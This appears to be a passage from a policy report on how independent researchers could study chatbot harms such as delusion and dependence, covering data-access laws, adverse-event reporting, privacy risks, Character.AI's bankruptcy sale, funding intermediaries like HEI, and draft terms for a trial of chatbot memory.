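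Someone outside the company would also have to check the figures. A draft children's online safety amendment from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) has a section on audits and reports in its rules for online platforms. An auditor could compare published totals with the underlying records, which readers can't do.

### A repository of harmful incidents

Drug regulators collect reports of *adverse events*, harmful incidents that follow the use of a product, whether or not the product caused them. Moore and colleagues, who studied the chat logs of 19 people with delusions, propose a similar system for chatbots, with a secure repository of anonymised adverse events that includes borderline cases.

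Borderline cases are important because a repository that held only disasters would have the same weakness as the 19 logs, which had no comparison group. The case of someone who almost believed that a chatbot was sentient, then talked to a friend and changed their mind, could show what prevents a delusion from taking hold. Including such cases also gives people less reason to argue about whether an incident was bad enough to report.

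Moore and colleagues have already built some of what a repository would need. They released their 28 codes and the software that applies them, which different companies could use to label incidents in the same way. A common format would also help, since they had to exclude some logs that were hard to process, such as image files.

In the United States, drug companies must report serious and unexpected side effects to the FDA within 15 days, while doctors and patients can report problems voluntarily. These reports can reveal harms too rare to appear in a trial. If one in 20,000 patients has a dangerous reaction, a trial of 3,000 people will probably include no cases, but a national reporting system may receive dozens.

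Analysts look for such harms by comparing the kinds of reports that different products receive. Suppose 30 of 200 reports about one chatbot involve delusions, compared with 50 of 1,000 reports about all the others. The first chatbot's share is three times as high (15% against 5%), which is a good reason to investigate. But its users aren't necessarily three times as likely to become delusional, because the chatbot may attract fewer reports about other problems, which would make delusions a larger share of its total.

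Calculating a rate of harm from reports requires knowing the number of people who could have been harmed (the *denominator*) and the share of cases that are reported. If *R* is the number of reports, *N* the number of users and *s* the share of cases reported, the rate is *R* / (*sN*). The same 500 genuine reports could therefore imply very different rates, depending on *N* and *s*.

| Users | Share of cases reported | Rate among users |
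|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1% | 1 in 200 |
| 10 million | 50% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 million | 1% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 100 million | 50% | 1 in 100,000 |

A developer could supply the number of users, but nobody knows what share of cases is reported, and that share changes. A newspaper story about chatbot delusions might double the number of reports in a month without any change in how many people become ill.

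Even perfect reporting of psychosis cases wouldn't show whether a chatbot caused them. Suppose 20 in every 100,000 people develop psychosis each year for reasons unrelated to AI. A chatbot with 100 million users would have 20,000 new cases among them each year even if it were harmless, and many of those people would have talked to it about their delusions. To tell whether the chatbot contributed, researchers would need to compare its users with similar people who didn't use it.

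Reports about chatbots would also need more detail than reports about drugs. A chatbot's replies depend on the model version, the memory settings and everything the user said earlier, so a report without those details would be close to useless. And if companies find incidents with their own classifiers, the company that searches most thoroughly will report the most. A regulator would have to make clear that it won't treat a large number of reports as proof of a bad product.

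### Protection for independent collection

Researchers can also collect data themselves, but they risk breaking a company's terms of use. The 2023 version of PATA would protect them from civil claims and criminal liability if they took care with users' privacy, didn't strain the service and used the data only to inform the public. It would cover automated collection, research accounts and data that users donate through a browser extension. A draft bill from the Senate Judiciary Committee would bar platforms from suing over covered research or journalism, even when the work violates their terms.

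The Knight First Amendment Institute supports the current bill partly for this reason (*Knight Institute Welcomes the Introduction of the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*). Its policy director, Nadine Farid Johnson, says that researchers now work "under the threat of serious legal liability" (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senators Coons, Cassidy, introduce bipartisan bill to boost social media transparency*, 2026).

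For chatbots, research accounts might be the most valuable part. With legal protection, researchers could run their simulated-user tests on the consumer app instead of the developer interface. The company could presumably still close their accounts, because protection from a lawsuit doesn't include a right to use the service.

PATA's protection, like its access rules, applies only to social platforms. Even if it were extended to chatbots, it might not cover donated conversations. The bill allows donation as a method, but limits what people may collect to public information, adverts and anything else the FTC decides won't unduly burden privacy. A private conversation could qualify only under the last category, so a researcher with the donor's full consent could still have to wait for the FTC's decision.

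### What could go wrong?

Privacy is the most serious objection to compelled access, because a long conversation contains hundreds of details that can identify the user even after names are removed. Imagine a user in a city of 600,000 people who mentions being a midwife, getting divorced last year and having a son. If one resident in 2,000 is a midwife, that leaves 300 people. If one in 100 of those divorced last year, that leaves three, and if a third of them have a son, that leaves one.

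Users didn't agree to this either. Smalley reports that, according to a Justice Department filing, Character.AI's chatbot told people who asked that it was a "safe, confidential space" and wouldn't share anything without their permission. PATA would require companies to notify users about data sharing, which is much weaker than asking for their consent. Medical researchers do sometimes study patients' records without individual consent, under strict ethical supervision, because a study of volunteers would miss the sickest people. This is a good argument for letting researchers analyse times, settings and safety flags, but it is less convincing for the text of someone's conversations about their marriage, unless the sample is small and the question can't be answered any other way.

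Cambridge Analytica got its Facebook data through an academic, so a university affiliation doesn't guarantee that data will be safe. PATA would forbid researchers from passing data on or trying to identify anyone, and even negligent violations could lead to civil or criminal penalties. It would also stop government bodies from seeking the data from researchers, which matters if the data include confessions of drug use. But because penalties can't make stolen conversations private again, it is safer to keep the records in a secure research environment, where researchers can study them without holding copies that could be lost.

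Companies also worry about trade secrets. Under PATA, the FTC would review every paper before publication for personal information and trade secrets. PolicySoup's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*, an automated summary of the 2025 bill, indicates that the bill keeps this review. An FTC official has less reason than a company to suppress an embarrassing result. But the 2023 text sets no deadline for the review. A company might also argue that the design of its memory feature is a trade secret. If the FTC agreed, a paper could report that the feature made people more dependent, but not how it worked.

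Political control is a related danger. Under the bill, judges can't review the agencies' decisions about which projects qualify. The bill forbids agencies to reject an application because of the researcher's political affiliation, but it doesn't stop them from rejecting one because the government dislikes the topic. An administration close to AI companies could turn down studies of dependence, and an administration hostile to the companies could approve almost nothing except those studies. Publishing every application with the reasons for the decision and letting researchers appeal to a court would both help.

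The cost would burden small companies most. Facebook said it spent more than $11 million sharing its link data, about a third of the winning bid for Character.AI's platform. But exempting small companies entirely would be a mistake, because companion apps are small and may be riskier per user. Character.AI's customers typically spend two hours a day on it, according to the filing that Smalley describes. Under a fairer rule, small companies would report a few standard totals and have to provide detailed records only if those totals looked worrying.

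Finally, a company might respond to an access law by keeping fewer records. It could stop labelling conversations for emotional dependence, or delete the labels after a week, and truthfully tell researchers that it had nothing to share. PATA would partly address this by letting the FTC decide how long companies must keep certain data. A retention rule wouldn't help if a company had never created the labels, so a law would also have to require some measurement.

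Publishing totals or analysing the data on site would answer some of these objections much better than others.

| Objection | Published totals | Analysis in a secure research environment |
|---|---|---|
| Data could identify someone | Mostly answered, except for very small groups | Only partly answered, because researchers may still read the text |
| Users didn't consent | Much weaker | Still strong for the text of conversations |
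| Theft or misuse | Mostly answered | Much weaker |
| Trade secrets | Weaker, though totals can reveal a company's growth | Weaker, but someone must check what leaves |
| Cost to small companies | Modest | Still strong, unless a public body pays |
| Political control | Officials choose what to count | Officials choose who gets in |
| Companies keep fewer records | Still applies | Still applies |

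### When a chatbot company fails

An access law is no use if the records disappear. Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to the court notice reproduced in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company said it would wind down the platform if it found no suitable buyer.

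*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for the platform with a bid of over $32 million. Adult users' chat histories would move to the new owner so that they could keep using their accounts, but the accounts and data of users under 18 would not be transferred. The court still has to approve the sale, and a hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

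Privacy advocates have good reason to be alarmed by the sale of Character.AI's chat logs in bankruptcy. Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) called bankruptcy a way to "get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge" (quoted in EPIC's *Character.AI Chat Logs for 20M Users Enter Chapter 11 Sale*). In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for anyone acquiring the platform and its users' data. The standard sale contract the company filed in November contained none of them (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*), but the judge could still impose conditions when approving the sale.

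The states later asked the judge to exclude certain sensitive data, and the models trained on them, from the sale. Jones (2026) supports this request in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* and argues that deleting children's conversations may not be enough, because a model can retain personal information from its training. The FTC has previously ordered companies to destroy both data and models. In 2022, it made WW International and its Kurbo app destroy models built with information collected from children under 13.

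Destroying everything would protect the children whose conversations the company held, but it would also destroy evidence of how the product affected them. Nobody could test how the model replied to a 14-year-old who said he wanted to die, or find out from the records how many teenagers were talking to it for hours each night. The company said in its announcement that teenagers' data won't go to the buyer, but it didn't say there whether anyone will keep them.

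A court could reduce this conflict by setting different rules for different kinds of records. Totals, lists of product changes and reports of internal studies reveal little about individuals, so an independent archive could keep them indefinitely. The archive could also hold a sealed copy of the models for a few years, for use only in approved safety tests. Conversations should probably be deleted unless the user, or a parent if the user is a child, asks to preserve them. Users could also have a few months to download their histories so that they could donate them to researchers later.

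None of this will happen by default in a bankruptcy, because the process exists to raise money for creditors, and an archive brings in none. The privacy ombudsman whose appointment Jones reports advises the court on behalf of users, but researchers have no equivalent.

### Access, suppression and funding

Bak-Coleman and colleagues treat burying internal studies, publishing selectively and funding selectively as different ways companies can influence science. A law that addresses one may not affect the others.

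| Measure | Does it give access? | Does it prevent suppression? | Does it reduce biased funding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PATA | Yes, but hardly at all for chatbots | The company can't veto approved outside studies; it needn't publish its own | No |
| UK research power | It could | Depends on the regulations | No |
| SB 243 | Only to totals | It makes one figure public each year | No |
| Adverse event repository | To reported cases | It would reveal incidents, if companies had to report them, but not unpublished studies | No |
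| Protection for independent collection | Only to what outsiders can gather | It stops some lawsuits against researchers | Slightly, by making research without company help easier |

For chatbots, the most useful first step would be to require every company to report a few comparable statistics, including its number of users and its classifiers' error rates. These statistics would supply the denominator that case reports lack, and they raise the fewest privacy concerns. Research on causes would still need individual records, and that need justifies the greater cost and risk of a secure research environment for the largest services.

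A separate rule would be needed to stop companies from suppressing their own research. It would require them to register studies of users' wellbeing when the studies begin, as drug companies register trials. PATA would require an annual list of approved outside projects, but not of a company's own studies.

Funding is the hardest problem to fix with an access law, because a company can influence a field even when everyone has the same data. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that Coca-Cola funded extensive research on the link between obesity and inactive lifestyles. The link is real, but studying it drew attention away from sugary drinks. An AI developer could likewise pay for excellent research on how loneliness leads people to chatbots. Even if anyone could request the same data, few researchers might have the money to study whether chatbots make users lonelier.

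## Which safeguards make a company-dependent study believable?

Even with data-access laws, a randomized test of ChatGPT's memory would need OpenAI's help, and the credibility of the result would depend on the terms of that help. Each of the usual safeguards addresses one problem and does little about the others.

| Safeguard | What it can prevent | What gets past it | Evidence for company studies |
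|---|---|---|---|
| Preregistration | Choosing the main outcome after seeing the results | Private trial runs; departures from the plan that nobody discloses | Positive results became rarer after drug trials began registering, but other things changed too |
| Registered report | A journal or author dropping a null result | Faulty data, which the journal has already agreed to publish | Reasoned only |
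| Independent ethics review | Experiments on people who never agreed to them | Poor measures and biased analysis | Reasoned only |
| Outside analysis | Selective statistics | Errors in the data before outsiders receive them | Weak; the difference in drug trials could be chance |
| Data audit | Missing users and mislabelled variables | Questions nobody asked | One clear case: a second data release exposed Facebook's missing users |
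| Open code | Mistakes in the analysis | Mistakes in extracting the data | Reasoned only |
| Time-limited comment | Long delays | Pressure on researchers who want more data later | Reasoned only |
| Guaranteed publication | Suppression of finished work | Studies designed to find nothing | Individual cases, such as Meta's 2020 project |
| Full disclosure of ties | Readers mistaking a company's partner for an outsider | The bias itself | Good evidence that authors often don't disclose |

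A "reasoned only" safeguard isn't necessarily doubtful, since we don't need a trial to know that a company with no veto can't use one. It is much less obvious how often preregistration changes what a team reports. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that one study from Meta's 2020 election project disclosed about three dozen departures from its plan. Disclosing them was better than hiding them, but readers still have to work out which ones affected the result.

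They also found that Meta's research blog lists more than a thousand recipients of its grants or fellowships, while a search found only 472 independent academic papers acknowledging Meta's funding. The comparison is rough because some recipients may have published nothing and others several papers.

Counting safeguards can be misleading too. Researchers who collect data through a company's interface often can't share that data, and those who re-analyse old records can't preregister in the usual way. A reader who gave each study one point for open data and one for preregistration might therefore rank a company's own study above an independent one.

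### When the company looks first

Even a registered report can mislead if the company already knows roughly what the study will find. Bak-Coleman and colleagues warn journals about studies in which company scientists could have had a "first look" at the results. The company can analyse its records privately and propose a joint study only if it likes the results.

Suppose that a chatbot's memory feature increases users' dependence by 0.10 standard deviations, and that a developer gave the feature to ten groups of users in ten different months. The developer privately estimates the effect in each group, with a standard error of 0.05. The lowest of the ten estimates will average about 0.02 by chance. If the developer offers academics only the data from the month with the lowest estimate, they can register an honest analysis plan, follow it exactly and almost always report no significant harm.

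An *access log* would record who analysed the data, when, and what they asked for. If an outside body kept the log, a journal could check whether anyone had already compared the ten months when the academics registered their plan, though the log couldn't prevent such a comparison. But a company's staff examine usage data every day for ordinary reasons, so many entries would be innocent, and the log would miss any analysis of a copy of the data.

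A *sealed holdout sample* offers more protection. Before anyone analyses the records, an outside body randomly selects half of the users in each group and locks their data away. The company can explore the other half freely. If the true effect is the same every month and the company picks its luckiest month, the sealed half of that month will still give an estimate of 0.10 on average, because luck in one half doesn't carry over to the other. The holdout can't help if the company picks a design that actually produces a smaller effect, such as measuring dependence after four days instead of four months. Both halves would then give the same wrong answer to the question people care about.

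With *prospective data collection*, researchers register their plan before the data exist, so nobody can have looked at the data first. Long studies of this kind are practical with a willing company. The Oxford Internet Institute and the developer FuturLab collected new data from over 11,000 players of the game *PowerWash Simulator* across 222 days. The company could still run a small private version first and go ahead only if it liked the result. Journals would need to know about studies that were never submitted to catch this. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that journals require independent ethics approval for company experiments, perhaps with registration, which would also give outsiders some idea of how many experiments go unpublished.

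The case for all three remedies rests on reasoning. Prospective collection seems best for a new trial, and a holdout is most useful when the records already exist but nobody has analysed them.

### Independent analysis of company data

*Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being* (Vuorre, Johannes and colleagues, 2022) kept playing records and survey answers separate until the end of data collection. Seven publishers, including Nintendo, Sony and Microsoft, emailed people who had recently played one of their games. The players answered questions about their mood and life satisfaction on a survey hosted by the University of Oxford, and the publishers invited them back two and four weeks later. At the end, the publishers sent records of how long each person had played, which the researchers matched to the answers using anonymous codes. Because the publishers did not have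 the answers, they could not use these data to check in advance whether heavy players were unhappier.

Joly (2022) reports in *Rest assured* that the publishers also had no control over publication. A charitable foundation funded the research programme, and the team released its data and code.

Across 38,935 players, an extra hour of play a day was associated with an improvement in mood of about 0.03 points on a 13-point scale (interval −0.09 to 0.16). Vuorre and colleagues estimate that a person's mood would have to change by about 0.26 points for them to notice. Players who felt compelled to play tended to feel worse afterwards, but that result was also uncertain.

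The weaknesses are mostly in who took part. The researchers approached more than 30 publishers, and only seven agreed. The University of Oxford's *Gaming does not appear harmful to mental health* (2022) describes months of negotiations. The publishers sent about 5.2 million invitations, and fewer than 1% led to a response. Only about 29% of the people who answered the first survey answered the third, and those who dropped out were less satisfied with their lives on average.

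The result depends on how the people who left felt, which nobody can check. More play appeared to improve mood when the researchers assumed that these people felt worse than the statistical model predicted, and to harm it when they assumed that these people felt better. The study also wasn't preregistered. It dropped the 1.9% of sessions that lasted over ten hours because these can be logging errors, but some may have been real sessions by people who couldn't stop playing.

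The paper calls its conclusions about cause tentative, which is easier to defend than the stronger claim Andrew Przybylski, a co-author, made in the press. He told Joly that the team had found "pretty conclusive evidence" that the amount of play has no bearing on wellbeing.

Later work has supported the general finding but not settled it. *Video game play is positively correlated with well-being* (Johannes, Vuorre and Przybylski, 2021) had found a small positive link between play and wellbeing using data from two companies. *Perceived value of video games, but not hours played, predicts mental well-being* (Ballou, Vuorre and colleagues, 2025) then examined 703 US adults who played 150 Nintendo games between them. Playing time did not predict wellbeing, but the tests were inconclusive on whether the effect was small enough to ignore.

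Chatbot researchers could divide the data in almost exactly the same way, with the developer holding the logs and a university holding the loneliness scores. But with a response rate below 1%, they could easily miss the few users who are most dependent on the chatbot.

### Analysis in a restricted environment

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) faced a harder privacy problem in *How People Use ChatGPT* because they studied what people discuss. A program removed personal details from a random sample of about 1.1 million conversations, and language models then sorted one message from each by topic. No researcher read the messages. The team checked the models' labels against human judgments on a public set of chatbot conversations. They published most of the instructions given to the models, and Harvard's ethics board approved the study.

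For part of a study of ChatGPT use, researchers used a *data clean room*, a controlled system in which two parties can combine their records without seeing each other's. They examined how about 130,000 people's use of ChatGPT varied with their jobs and education. Before running any analysis, the researchers needed approval from a committee of six coauthors and then from the outside partner that supplied the employment data. The partner allowed only results that covered at least 100 users, and deleted its dataset when the study ended.

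These rules protected users' privacy well, but they weren't designed to make the study independent. Six of the seven authors listed OpenAI as an employer or affiliation, and the seventh was David Deming, a Harvard economist. At least five of the six people on the committee therefore had ties to the company. The partner could refuse a query that endangered privacy, but nothing in the procedure stopped the team from dropping a query whose answer it disliked. Deleting the employment data also means nobody can repeat that analysis.

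The 100-user minimum would seriously hinder research on rare harms. At OpenAI's estimate of 0.07%, about 91 of 130,000 users would show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. The clean room would have suppressed that count, and comparing users with memory on and off would have split it into even smaller groups.

Chatterji and colleagues found that 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, a share they call "fairly small". At June 2025 volume, that would be about 50 million messages a day. The sample left out anyone who said they were under 18 or had opted out of having their messages used for training, as well as deleted conversations. These exclusions may have removed some of the most painful conversations, so the true share could be higher.

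OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* presented the paper's findings as support for the company's belief that access to AI should be "a basic right", but a count of what people type can't show that access should be a right.

A clean room would be more convincing for wellbeing research if a committee with no ties to the developer decided which queries to allow and published every query submitted, including those it refused and those that never led to a paper. Clinicians could study small groups inside the room, while the public saw only totals.

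### Joint funding through an intermediary

The Health Effects Institute (HEI), which studies air pollution, has faced the same mistrust since 1980. A 1977 US law had required vehicle companies to test the health effects of their emissions. The companies and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) got on badly, and *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*, a talk by HEI's then president (Greenbaum, 2022), describes the result as "dueling, defensive science". The two sides set up HEI as a non-profit to do the research instead. EPA's *Grantee Research Project Results* says that half of HEI's core funding comes from the agency and half from 28 companies that make or sell vehicles or engines.

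The EPA and the companies agree on the Health Effects Institute (HEI) board, whose members can't be affiliated with either. The board appoints one committee to choose and oversee studies and another to review the results, and the sponsors don't approve the committee members. According to HEI's *Strategic Research Plan 2025–2030* (2025), sponsors may suggest topics and comment on draft calls for proposals, but they have no part in selecting, overseeing or reviewing studies. Outside auditors check studies that involve human subjects or are likely to influence regulation. HEI publishes every result, with a critical commentary from the review committee, and takes no position on policy.

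The Health Effects Institute (HEI) has published findings that vehicle makers can't have wanted. Its 2022 review found that traffic pollution remains an important public health concern, and a study described in its *HEI Annual Report 2025* found that national tailpipe rules had probably reduced harm to newborns. An institute controlled by its funders would be unlikely to publish either finding, though this doesn't prove that funding had no effect on the rest of HEI's work.

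Setting up such a body takes time, and HEI's early pace would be far too slow for research on chatbots. The US Government Accountability Office's *Air Quality Standards* found that HEI had completed only four of its 49 projects when it was reviewed in 1986, six years after its founding.

The balance between EPA and industry funding is also fragile. The EPA gave HEI $25 million for 2015 to 2020, according to the agency's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019). HigherGov, a site that compiles federal grant records, lists $15 million for the five years from September 2025. In the year to June 2025, HEI's air pollution programme received $5.3 million from industry and $2.2 million from the EPA, down from $4.3 million. One year's accounts can reflect the timing of payments, and the EPA paid another $5.1 million for separate energy research. But if industry keeps paying at this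 rate, the new EPA grant, worth $3 million a year, would make up only about 36% of the two sponsors' combined support for air pollution research.

Anyone with the right instruments can measure the air beside a road, which also gave HEI an advantage that chatbot researchers lack. An AI version of HEI would need a right to the companies' data as well as their money.

### Who would spend the 3 to 5%?

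Matias and Epps propose that AI firms spend 3 to 5% of their annual research budgets on "genuinely-independent safety science". They credit the idea to Alondra Nelson, who borrowed it from the Human Genome Project. From 1990, the project's leaders reserved that share of its research budget to study the project's ethical, legal and social implications.

For a firm that spends $5 billion a year on research, the share would be $150 million to $250 million. That would pay for about 230 to 390 grants of the size Matias and Epps give as typical for the US National Institute of Mental Health. It could end the shortage of large independent trials, but only if someone defined what counts as research spending and what the money must be used for. Otherwise, a company could reduce the share by classifying most of its computing costs as product development, or spend all of it on preventing cyberattacks,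 which is safety research but has no bearing on loneliness.

Matias and Epps don't say who would allocate the money. If the companies did, the plan could make industrial selection worse, because they would have far more money to give to laboratories whose methods suit them. A government agency would remove that problem but could favour whatever topics its current leaders like. The genome project is a weak precedent because it was a public programme without a product to defend. Matias and Epps say that its ethics research worked, at least when researchers were free to challenge the genomics establishment.

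An intermediary like HEI seems the best option. Companies would pay into a common fund several years in advance, so that no single firm could punish an unwelcome result by leaving. The intermediary would need board members not chosen by the companies alone, and a separate budget for psychological effects. Staffing it would be difficult, because even $150 million is more than eleven times HEI's total revenue last year, and many of the experts who could judge the proposals have industry ties.

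### Terms for a trial of chatbot memory

Suppose a developer and a university agree to test whether memory makes users more dependent. They recruit 10,000 consenting adults, switch memory off for half of them and follow everyone for six months. The contract might include these terms.

| Subject | Draft term |
|---|---|
| Randomization | A university statistician assigns the users. The company applies the assignments, and researchers check them with test accounts hidden in both groups. |
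| Plan | The academics have the final say over the plan and the paper. They register the plan before anyone enrols. |
| Data | The company sends usage records every week to a trustee that neither side controls. The university runs the surveys, and the company can't see anyone's answers. |
| Audit | An outside auditor compares the records with data that some participants download themselves. |
| Company review | The company has 30 days to point out errors, personal data or security flaws. An independent arbiter settles disputes within 14 days. The company may publish a reply but can't delay or block the paper. |
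| Product changes | The company logs every change to the model, its instructions, memory and safety filters, with the date and the users affected. Both groups get the same changes, except in an emergency, which the company reports within 48 hours. |
| Safety | An independent board sees the results for each group during the trial and can stop it. |
| Money | The company pays the full cost in advance into an account that a third party controls. |
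| Publication | The researchers publish the results within a year of the last survey, whatever they are, with the contract and everyone's ties. |
| Withdrawal | The company publishes its reasons. The trustee keeps the data it has received, and the researchers keep enough money to analyse and publish them. |

Some of these terms have precedents in Meta's 2020 election project, where the academics had the final say and the company had no veto. With a change log, the researchers could have told readers about the 63 temporary measures.

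The company has to know who has memory switched off so it can compare how much the two groups use the chatbot. The survey answers need to be hidden from it because, if it could see that the group with memory was becoming more dependent, it could find an excuse to withdraw. No contract can realistically force a company to continue the experiment, but with weekly data deliveries and advance payment, the researchers would still have three months of data if the company withdrew after three months.

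With 5,000 people in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.056 standard deviations. If a fifth of them dropped out, the effect would have to be about 0.063 standard deviations for the same chance of detection. As in the deactivation trials, participants would know what they had given up, and the most dependent users might refuse to take part. To encourage them to join, the company could promise that when the trial ended, it would restore everything the chatbot had stored about them.

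### Questions for readers

A reader without access to the contract can still ask these questions of a published study:

- Could anyone at the company have seen the results, or a trial run, before the researchers registered the plan?
- Who extracted the data, and did anyone outside the company check them against another source?
- Which users, conversations or time periods are missing?
- Was the study large and long enough to find the harm that people are worried about?
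- Did the product change during the study, and who kept the record?
- Could the company delay, edit or block the paper, or end the study early?
- Who paid, and what other ties do the authors have to anyone with a stake in the result?
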